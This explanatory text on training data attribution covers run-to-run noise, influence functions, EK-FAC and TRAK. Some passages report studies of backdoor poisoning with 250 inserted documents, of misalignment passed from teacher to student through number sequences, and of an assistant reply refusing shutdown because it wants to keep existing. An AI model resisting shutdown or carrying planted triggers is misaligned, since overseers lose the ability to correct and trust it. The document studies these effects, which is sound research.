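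Averaging over many training runs reduces the random variation, but slowly. Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 from run to run, and the true effect of training example z on that loss is 0.001. The standard error of an average over N runs is 0.1/√N, so it takes 10,000 runs to reduce it to 0.001, which is still as large as the effect. The comparison needs another 10,000 runs without z, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.0014.

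Hammoudeh and Lowd give the general rule that estimating one example's effect with a standard error of σ takes a number of models at least proportional to 1/σ², so measuring all n examples one at a time takes a number at least proportional to n/σ². Halving the standard error quadruples these minimums. At 10,000 runs per example, measuring every K2-Horizon pretraining sequence would take 18 trillion training runs.

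Using the same random numbers for training runs with and without an example may do little to isolate that example's influence. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared pairs of short training runs that were identical except for a slight change to a single starting weight. The resulting networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Deleting an example is also a small change, and its effect can grow in the same way, with little connection to the example's content.

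Direct measurements confirm that chance dominates leave-one-out scores. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured these scores for 200 test examples in models that differed only in their random starting weights. The correlations between scores from different starts averaged below 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) used training sets small enough to test every pair of a training image and a test image. One set had 150 images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 small photographs. For each training image, they compared models trained with and without it, using ten runs of each kind and the last five saved versions from each run. They calculated a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of seeing an average effect at least as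 large as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

| Source of randomness | Average p-value, digits | Average p-value, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of examples only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The 0.692 is odd, because a well-calibrated test should average 0.5 even if no image had any effect, so the figures are more useful for comparing the settings than as exact probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with an effect that consistently exceeded the noise, but these were rare. They advise trusting attribution only for such pairs. Their training sets were tiny, and dilution should make the typical effect even smaller in a large dataset.

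Another response is to include the randomness of training in the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a dataset as determining a range of possible models, from which training picks one. An example's influence is the change in that whole range when the example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A score based on averages would rank this second point low, despite its large effect on how closely the models agreed.

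This approach describes the models that a dataset tends to produce. A developer needs that information before training again, but someone refused a loan wants to know about the specific model used in that decision.

### Why effects do not add up

Developers often want to score a group of examples, such as everything from one website or data supplier. Adding up the individual scores is easy, but the total can be too low or too high, as the group of 1,000 medical pages shows. The pages' leave-one-out effects add up to 0, even though deleting the whole group lowers performance by 0.1. Adding any one of the pages to a dataset that has none of them raises performance by 0.1, so the individual gains add up to 100, but adding all 1,000 pages still raises performance by only 0.1.

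Some examples are also useful only in combination. Suppose one document reveals that a company's new drug is code-named Heron, and another lists Heron's side effects. A model needs both to answer a question about the drug's side effects. If a correct answer adds 0.1 to the model's score, deleting either document or both lowers the score by 0.1. The two leave-one-out effects therefore sum to 0.2, twice the effect of deleting both documents.

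Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether the estimated effects of single examples add up to the effect of removing a whole group. They used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, then removed each group and retrained. They compared the results with sums of influence-function scores, which estimate the effect of each example without retraining. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effects. A developer could therefore use the sums to identify which supplier's data mattered most, but not to predict how much the model would change without it. The ranking may not be as accurate for deep networks, which generally lack the single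 best set of parameters that this kind of logistic regression has. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples showing that the pattern need not hold in general.

A more recent method, from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026), adds a correction for every pair of examples. It does this because removing examples shifts the model's parameters, and the loss on the query is a curved function of that shift. Suppose, for illustration, that shifting one parameter by d changes the loss by d + 5d². Removing either of two similar examples shifts the parameter by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.15. Removing both shifts it by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.4, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate effects. If removing the second example shifted the parameter by −0.1 instead, the separate effects would be 0.15 and −0.05, which sum to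 0.1, but removing both would leave the loss unchanged.

Heo and colleagues found that the corrected estimates tracked retraining better than plain sums on all six combinations of dataset and model they tried, including a small deep network for images. The estimates also show that similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between the classes. However, the correction is based on the curvature of the loss near the trained parameters. It would probably miss a sudden change like the one in the coverage model, where removing copies has no effect until the last one is gone.

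Training examples can interact to produce a behaviour even when some of them have no visible connection to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete nineteenth-century bird name. At most 10% of the model's answers to Michael on general topics then sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. When the team added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

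The added examples reduced the old names to about 3% of the data but made their effect much stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast led training to link the old-fashioned style to Michael instead of to questions about birds. A search for old-fashioned text would find only the 600 old names and miss the 20,000 modern ones, without which the behaviour hardly appears.

### The order and stages of training

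The leave-one-out effect treats the training set as an unordered collection, but a network processes its examples in sequence. Suppose an example shifts a parameter slightly at one step. Equations that Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive for gradient descent imply that each later step multiplies what remains of the shift by about

1 − step size × curvature

where the curvature is the second derivative of the loss for that step's batch. (With many parameters, a table of second derivatives called the Hessian takes its place.) With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the factor is 0.9, and after 50 more steps only about 0.5% of the shift remains. If the curvature is zero, the shift persists. If it is negative, the shift grows, which is one way that a slight change to a starting weight could end in many different predictions. An example's effect can therefore depend on when the network saw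 it as well as on what it contained.

Training in stages makes it unclear what "without z" means. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon team had versions of their model attempt tasks and trained them on the scored attempts. If the team deleted one web page and pretrained again, the new model would make somewhat different attempts. A researcher could reuse the old attempts, but then the new model would learn from attempts it did not make. If the new model made its own attempts instead, deleting one page would change much of the later training data. The two procedures can give different effects for the same page, and the definition does not specify which to use.

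Model-written data, which made up most of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens, makes influence harder to trace. If a model has rewritten a web page in 20 ways, deleting the original leaves 20 near-duplicates, so the original's leave-one-out effect may be close to zero even though every rewrite depends on it. Removing the page's influence would require finding the rewrites too. If the rewriting model had also learned from the page, some influence could remain in that model's other output.

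### What outsiders can see of a training set

A developer can at least inspect its own data. Most other people have to rely on documents such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company prepared for the model's release in the European Union. The summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and more than a billion images, the highest size ranges on the form.

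It lists the sources by broad category:

- public datasets, including Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), and material from the GitHub and Hugging Face platforms
- licensed datasets and other private datasets from third parties
- pages that Anthropic's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026
- conversations and coding sessions from users who allowed it, as well as data from employees' use of internal models
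- text and images generated by other models, some of them unreleased
- printed texts that the company acquired

This is enough to establish, for example, that training included some user conversations and model-written text. But a website's author can't learn from it whether the model was trained on a particular page, how many copies were used, or at what stage. An outsider who suspects that a document caused an answer can't remove the document and retrain the model, or use estimation methods that need the full dataset. For Claude Opus 5, only Anthropic and anyone it gives access to could attempt the attribution.

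### Memorised examples

Still, single examples sometimes have very large effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that deep networks can reach almost zero loss even on randomly labelled data, which is possible only if they memorise individual examples. Suppose one photograph of a cat is labelled "truck". A network that has memorised it might give "truck" a probability of 0.99 for that photograph, a loss of 0.01. A network trained without it might give a probability of 0.001, a loss of 6.91. The leave-one-out effect is the difference between these losses, 6.9, and it would be about the same whether the collection had a thousand photographs or a billion.

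According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Feldman and Zhang measure how much a model has memorised an example by that example's influence on the model's performance on it. Memorising a mislabelled picture of a cat is useless, but Vitaly Feldman has argued that memorisation can be necessary for accuracy. Real datasets contain many kinds of case that appear only once or twice. If such a case turns up again in use, the model may have only the one remembered example to rely on.

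A memorised example has a tiny weight in the total loss, but hardly any other example counteracts it, so its influence isn't diluted. Such a large effect should also be easier to distinguish from chance, which makes memorised text one of the more promising targets for attribution. But the effect is narrow. It may explain why a model recites somebody's phone number, but it does little to explain why a model is rude to most of its users.

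### A few hundred documents

Small sets of documents can also influence very large models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many harmful documents they had to insert into pretraining data to create a hidden fault that made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 documents reliably created the fault, but 100 did not. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calculated that the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

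In these experiments, the influence of the inserted documents depended on their number rather than their share of the data. If share had determined influence, a dataset 40 times as large would have needed about 40 times as many documents for the same effect. This seriously weakens the dilution argument as applied to groups. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase, so adding more ordinary text does little to counteract what the model learned from the inserted documents.

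The result doesn't show that any one document was important, because the other 249 would probably have created the fault just as well without it. Each document's leave-one-out effect could therefore be too small to measure. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the number of documents needed stays nearly constant for larger models or more complex behaviour, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to such documents depends on model size and on how far training has progressed.

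### Influence without visible content

In the poisoning experiments, a person who read the documents could have seen that something was wrong with them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where reading the data would not help. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

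Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. The team removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining data still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. Students trained instead on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for errors and signs of misalignment, gave misaligned answers to about 8%.

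The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model or very similar ones. A theorem in the paper helps to explain why. For a squared-error loss, the core of the argument is short. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of rates at which the outputs for some input change with the parameters. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about J d. A student that starts from the original model and learns to match the teacher moves in the direction

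Jᵀ J d

The inner product of this move with d is the squared length of J d, which is never negative. So unless J d is zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even on an unrelated input. If the student starts from a different model, it has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The researchers found that the effect appeared only for some sizes of the correction and vanished when training adjusted all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. At one setting, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as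 training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

These results show that the trait's transmission in open language models is fragile. They are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of the student's move but not its size. "Artifact" may be too strong a word, because Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the effect has been more reliable in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning Nief and colleagues could not examine.

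Each number sequence's influence may still be diluted, since removing one of several thousand would probably change little. But the sequences all come from the same teacher and push the student in a common direction, so their tiny effects add up. A developer who ruled out every example with a score near zero would rule out all the sequences that together changed the student.

Content filters can't find such data, so it is a natural test for attribution methods that ignore content. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three gradient-based methods on three models. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings, but some were more reliable than others, and the team concludes that developers can't yet depend on them as a filter.

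## Influence functions: estimating the effect of an example without retraining

An influence function estimates an example's leave-one-out effect from the trained network, without another training run. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how much one observation could change a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

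### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give one of those examples, z, a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss + ε × loss on z

An example's normal weight in the average is 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. The effect on a query follows in three steps:

1. At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The new term adds ε × g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The total is no longer zero, so the minimum moves.
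2. If the parameters shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The total gradient returns to zero when HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g.
3. This shift changes the loss on the query by about qᵀΔ, where q is the gradient of the query's loss.

Putting in ε = −1/n gives

estimated effect of z = (1/n) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

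The training gradient g describes how the loss on z changes with the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves more gently. The query gradient q converts that shift into a change in the query's loss.

The result has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect, so a positive value means z helped to produce the output. Sign conventions vary between papers. Koh and Liang report how adding weight to z changes the loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. Studies of language models often track the log-probability of the answer instead, which makes those scores positive.

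### The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10

Take a model with one parameter, m, which it predicts every time. If the loss on an example x is (m − x)²/2, the best m is the mean of the data, which is 4 for the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 10 would shift the mean by

(1/4) × (1/1) × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate of −1.5 is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing −1.5 by the remaining fraction, 0.75, gives −2.

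Suppose the query is a new value, 8. Its gradient is 4 − 8 = −4, so the estimated effect of the 10 is (1/4) × (−4) × (−6) = 6, which means the 10 helped to predict the 8. The true effect is 10, since the loss rises from 8 to 18 when the 10 is removed. For a query of 2, the estimate is −3, so the 10 made that prediction worse.

In a larger dataset with the same mean, both the influence of a 10 and the error in the estimate shrink:

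| Number of examples | Estimated change in mean | True change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −0.06 | −0.0606 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −0.0006 | −0.00060006 | 0.00000006 |

The influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the gap roughly in proportion to 1/n². So the formula is most accurate when an example's effect is tiny, but that is also when run-to-run noise makes the effect hardest to check.

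The error returns when a large group of examples is removed. Removing both the 3 and the 10 from the original four values changes the mean by −2.5, but the two individual estimates sum to −1.25. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms for such cases, which brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining in linear models.

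Koh and Liang also adapt the formula to estimate the effect of correcting an example, by moving its weight from the old version to the new one. If the 10 was a typo for 2, the gradients for the old and new values are −6 and 2, and the estimated change is (1/4) × (−6 − 2) = −2. This is exact because the number of examples, and therefore the curvature, stays the same.

### Rare and memorised examples

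The inverse Hessian can cancel the factor of 1/n. The lender that kept a separate average for lighthouse keepers had made them four of its million loans, and one had defaulted. With the squared loss used above, the curvature for that average is four millionths, because only four loans affect it. Its inverse is 250,000, and multiplying by 1/n leaves 1/4. The gradient for the defaulted loan is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the formula estimates that removing the loan would lower the predicted risk by 18.75 percentage points, while the true fall is 25. The other 999,996 loans affect neither the estimate nor its error.

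The formula does far worse on a memorised example. The network had memorised the cat photograph labelled "truck", giving that label a probability of 0.99, and the true effect of the photograph was 6.9. Suppose that one parameter, a score for "truck", stores the memorised label and that no other example affects it. With the logarithmic loss, the photograph's gradient is −0.01 and the curvature is 0.0099/n, so the estimated effect is 0.01²/0.0099, or about 0.01. The gradient is small because the network already fits the photograph, and it does not depend on how badly the network would predict the label without training on the photograph.

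One known problem, according to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is that influence functions tend to rank confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. This is a serious weakness for anyone tracing memorised text.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. They trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image that the model got wrong. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on the loss for that image, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They then tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. To measure the true effects for this network, they removed an image and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. This choice affects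 the comparison. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.86 for the 100 training images with the largest estimated effects.

Koh and Liang's most persuasive example is a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The problem was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for a child the model got wrong, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

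The formula also helped find mislabelled emails. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by each one's estimated influence on the model's loss for that same email. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first.

Unlike large language models, these models were small and, apart from the convolutional network, close to meeting the conditions that the derivation assumes.

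### A Hessian too large to store

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 98 million terabytes. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so a faster computer would not make inversion practical.

The formula uses only the product H⁻¹q, a vector with one number per parameter, so there is no need to compute the whole inverse. A program can compute this vector once for each query and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Researchers combine several approximations to compute H⁻¹q.

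The Gauss-Newton approximation replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. Suppose a network with one parameter outputs θ², the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 0.5, the true second derivative is −2.5, the sum of 1 from the curvature of the loss and −3.5 from the curvature of θ². Gauss-Newton keeps only the 1. With a negative second derivative, step 2 of the derivation would find a maximum instead of a minimum. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature in any direction.

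The curvature can still be zero, because a network with more parameters than it needs has many directions in which the loss is flat. Zero has no inverse, so damping adds a constant, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 1 barely changes, from 1 to 0.99, but the inverse of a curvature of 0.0001 falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping therefore shrinks effects that pass through nearly flat directions much more than those that pass through sharply curved ones.

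This suppression can hide rare patterns. In the lighthouse example, the same damping cuts the estimated fall in risk from 18.75 percentage points to 0.0075. A real network doesn't have a separate parameter for each occupation, so the reduction may be less extreme, but the choice of λ always affects the estimate. Deng and colleagues describe evidence that accuracy is sensitive to λ and falls significantly when λ is too small. They add that λ is hard to tune without true effects to compare with.

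Iterative solvers avoid writing out the matrix at all. To find the inverse of a curvature of 0.5, for instance, start from 1 and repeatedly apply

new value = 1 + (1 − 0.5) × old value

The results are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the right answer, 2. LiSSA, a solver that Koh and Liang used, applies the same rule to all the parameters at once, with a fresh sample of training examples at each step. Each step takes about as much compute as a gradient. The method accounts for interactions between all parameters, but it may need thousands of steps and has to start again for every query. The estimate converges most slowly in nearly flat directions, so stopping early acts like extra damping.

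### How EK-FAC shrinks the problem

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), an approximation that does most of its computation once per model instead of once per query.

EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, so it drops all interactions between layers. The remaining blocks of the curvature matrix can still be too large to invert directly. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

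The next reduction uses the way backpropagation computes gradients. For one token, a weight's gradient is the activity entering the weight multiplied by an error signal from the layer's output. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC extends, stores one table of the average products of pairs of input activities and another of the average products of pairs of error signals. It then combines the tables as if activities and error signals were independent. For this layer, the two tables have about 285 million entries.

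The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose that, for a certain weight, the activity is 2 and the signal is 0 on half of all tokens, and the activity is 0 and the signal is 2 on the other half. The gradient is always zero, and so is the curvature. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activity, 2, by the average squared signal, 2, and estimates the curvature as 4.

EK-FAC keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly. In the example, it gets 0, which is correct. The correction needs only one extra number per weight. EK-FAC still leaves out any interaction between those directions, as well as all the interactions between layers that K-FAC dropped.

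In a controlled classification experiment, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, even though the influence formula itself rests on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. Most of the error came from K-FAC's incorrect curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports an improvement from this correction, although EK-FAC did less well on convolutional networks than on simpler ones.

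EK-FAC is still used in 2026, often adapted to a particular purpose. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, divides each score by a measure of the training gradient's size so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. This may improve a ranking, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing a sentence. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the correction and one of K-FAC's two tables. It can do this because it only uses the scores to check whether a batch of prompts looks unusual.

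### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier influence-function studies had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues covered only the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights, and set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

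Even with EK-FAC, computing a training gradient for every pretraining sequence would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and repeating this for each query would multiply that amount. The team therefore compressed the query gradients so that one pass over the data could serve many queries, and searched at least 10 million sequences instead of the full dataset. (The next section covers other ways of compressing gradients.) For some queries they also searched the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this would miss texts that make the same point in different words.

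Influence was concentrated, but not in a handful of texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence makes the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Across eight queries to the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many sequences collectively, which fits the dilution argument in the previous section. The low scores are weaker evidence against memorisation because of how the formula treats examples a model already fits well.

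Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a similar concentration of influence when they traced a model component instead of an answer. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. In small models, the top 10% of training samples contributed up to half of the total influence on these heads. Removing high-influence samples delayed the heads or temporarily weakened them, but the models eventually reached similar scores.

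Model size changed which texts were influential. In one query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but were about subjects like church history and Israeli politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks a spaceship's crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. These texts shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. The larger models also showed more influence between texts in different languages.

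Despite this generalisation, a sequence had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For a query that asks for the first president of the United States, a text that mentions the first president before naming George Washington could score highly, while one that names him first would score near zero.

The lists of top sequences deserve some caution. Grosse and colleagues noticed that many high-scoring sequences looked irrelevant when a few tokens accounted for nearly all the influence, and they usually left these out of the examples they showed. They could not tell whether such sequences were errors or real influences, so the published examples may make the method look more sensible than its raw output would. The assistant's replies also came from a larger, fine-tuned model, whereas the influence scores describe smaller models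 after pretraining only. At best, the Hal passage helps explain how a model could produce such a reply, but not why the finished assistant produced it.

### What the number means for an unfinished network

The derivation assumed that the average loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the resulting mismatch with retraining to five sources:

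- Retraining from the original starting weights may end at a different minimum from training on from the finished network.
- Damping holds the new parameters near the old ones.
- Retraining may finish learning that the first run left incomplete.
- The formula replaces curves with straight lines.
- The solver computes H⁻¹q only approximately.

Across all their tasks, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch. The last two, which are errors in the calculation itself, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the example.

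They call that answer the proximal Bregman response function. To find the response to removing z, start from the trained network and choose the parameters that minimise

average change in predictions − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained parameters

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second makes the network fit z less well, and the third is the damping. "Proximal" refers to staying close, and the first term measures change with a Bregman divergence. For the squared loss used earlier, this divergence is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. It does not depend on the correct labels, so even a half-trained network counts as optimal until z loses some weight.

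Suppose that training on the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped early, at m = 3.5. Retraining fully without the 3 gives 4.33, a rise of 0.83, but 0.5 of that comes from finishing the training rather than from removing the 3. The influence formula estimates a rise of 0.125, which is closer to the proximal Bregman response, a rise of 0.17 without damping.

Bae and colleagues compared the formula with three versions of the true effect on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each figure is the correlation between estimated and measured changes in test loss:

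| Network | Retraining from the original start | Training on from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures in the first two columns are imprecise because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but they differ greatly from those in the last column. The last column's results are weaker by rank correlation, with 0.52 for LeNet. Koh and Liang's much higher figure of 0.86 came from the 100 examples with the largest estimated effects, while Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random. Most random deletions have effects close to zero, which are harder to predict.

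This makes an influence score meaningful for an unfinished network, but the score no longer estimates the effect of retraining. That may matter little to an engineer looking for mislabelled examples, because the response still identifies examples that conflict with the rest of the data. For a developer who wants to know what the next model would be like without a supplier's data, the scores are nearly useless, as the first column shows. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response rather than against retraining. They expect influence functions to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

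### A shift in the range of possible models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another interpretation, based on their idea that a dataset determines a range of possible models. They first follow an example's effect through one training run. Where the curvature is positive, later steps shrink the effect, but training also returns repeatedly to the example, adding a new push each time.

For the mean of the four numbers, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the 10 is −6. With a step size of 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the accumulated effect and adds 0.1 × (−6). Starting from zero, the effect goes to −0.6, −1.14, −1.63 and so on, and approaches −6, where the amount lost at each step equals the amount added. Dividing by n = 4 gives −1.5, as the influence formula does.

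Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this result for losses with any number of minima. Under certain conditions, the accumulated effect of an example over a long training run converges to the influence formula, calculated at the minimum that run reached, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. If a developer trains many models and shifts each by its own influence estimate, the shifted models approximate the range of models that retraining without the example would produce. The researchers think poor agreement with a single retrained model may come from randomness in training rather than a fault in the formula.

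The theorem requires that the step sizes shrink suitably, that training settles into a minimum quickly enough, and that the example does not push the parameters in the flat directions. In a small regression experiment, the correlation between the formula's estimates and the effect tracked through training reached about 90% late in the run. In the published version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that the approach helped them choose which images to drop from the training data of vision transformers.

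These conditions are much weaker than requiring a single minimum, but they still assume that training has converged. Language model pretraining usually stops well before that, so an early example may not have had time to reach the balance the result depends on. Bae's interpretation covers unfinished training but describes only changes close to one particular network. Neither result shows that influence scores predict what happens when someone retrains a large language model.

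In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests (a later section compares such tests). They blame approximation errors and incomplete fine-tuning, but also the way influence is defined, because a change in a language model's parameters does not reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

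## Cheaper and alternative ways to link outputs to training data

An influence function needs the gradient of every training example it scores, and a search with EK-FAC recomputes those gradients for each new batch of queries. Researchers have tried to avoid this by storing gradients in compressed form, following the training run, retraining on many subsets of the data, comparing activity inside the network, searching the text, and building networks that are easier to trace. These approaches don't all estimate the same quantity, and some of the fastest don't estimate the effect of removing an example.

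### Storing compressed gradients

Storing each training gradient would avoid recomputing it, but would require too much space. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Gradients for 1.8 billion sequences, the size of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, would take up about 29 billion gigabytes.

Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers. Each number is the sum of all the gradient's entries with random signs, and the program uses the same signs for every example and query. For example, a training gradient of (3, 1) and a query gradient of (2, 4) have an inner product of 10. With two plus signs, the sums are 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. With a plus and a minus, they are 2 and −2, which multiply to −4. The average of the two products is the correct 10, although each product alone is far off. Averaging the products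 from k random sums shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√k, however many entries the gradient has.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an attribution method on this idea. They treat the trained network as linear in its parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression with projected gradients as its inputs. Statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and TRAK uses a simplified version:

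score of z = qᵀ (TᵀT)⁻¹ g × (1 − p)

Here q and g are the projected gradients of the query and of training example z, T is the table of projected gradients for the whole training set, and p is the probability the network gives to the right answer for z. The middle term replaces the inverse Hessian. TRAK averages the terms of this formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

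The averaging should also help with memorised examples, which influence functions tend to miss. The network that memorised the cat photograph labelled "truck" gave that label a probability of 0.99, so 1 − p is only 0.01. If each network trains on a random half of the data, about half of them train without the photograph and give "truck" a probability near zero, so the average of 1 − p is about 0.5. However, few developers can afford to train several copies of a large language model. Park and colleagues suggest using saved versions from a single run instead, but those may all have been trained on the photograph.

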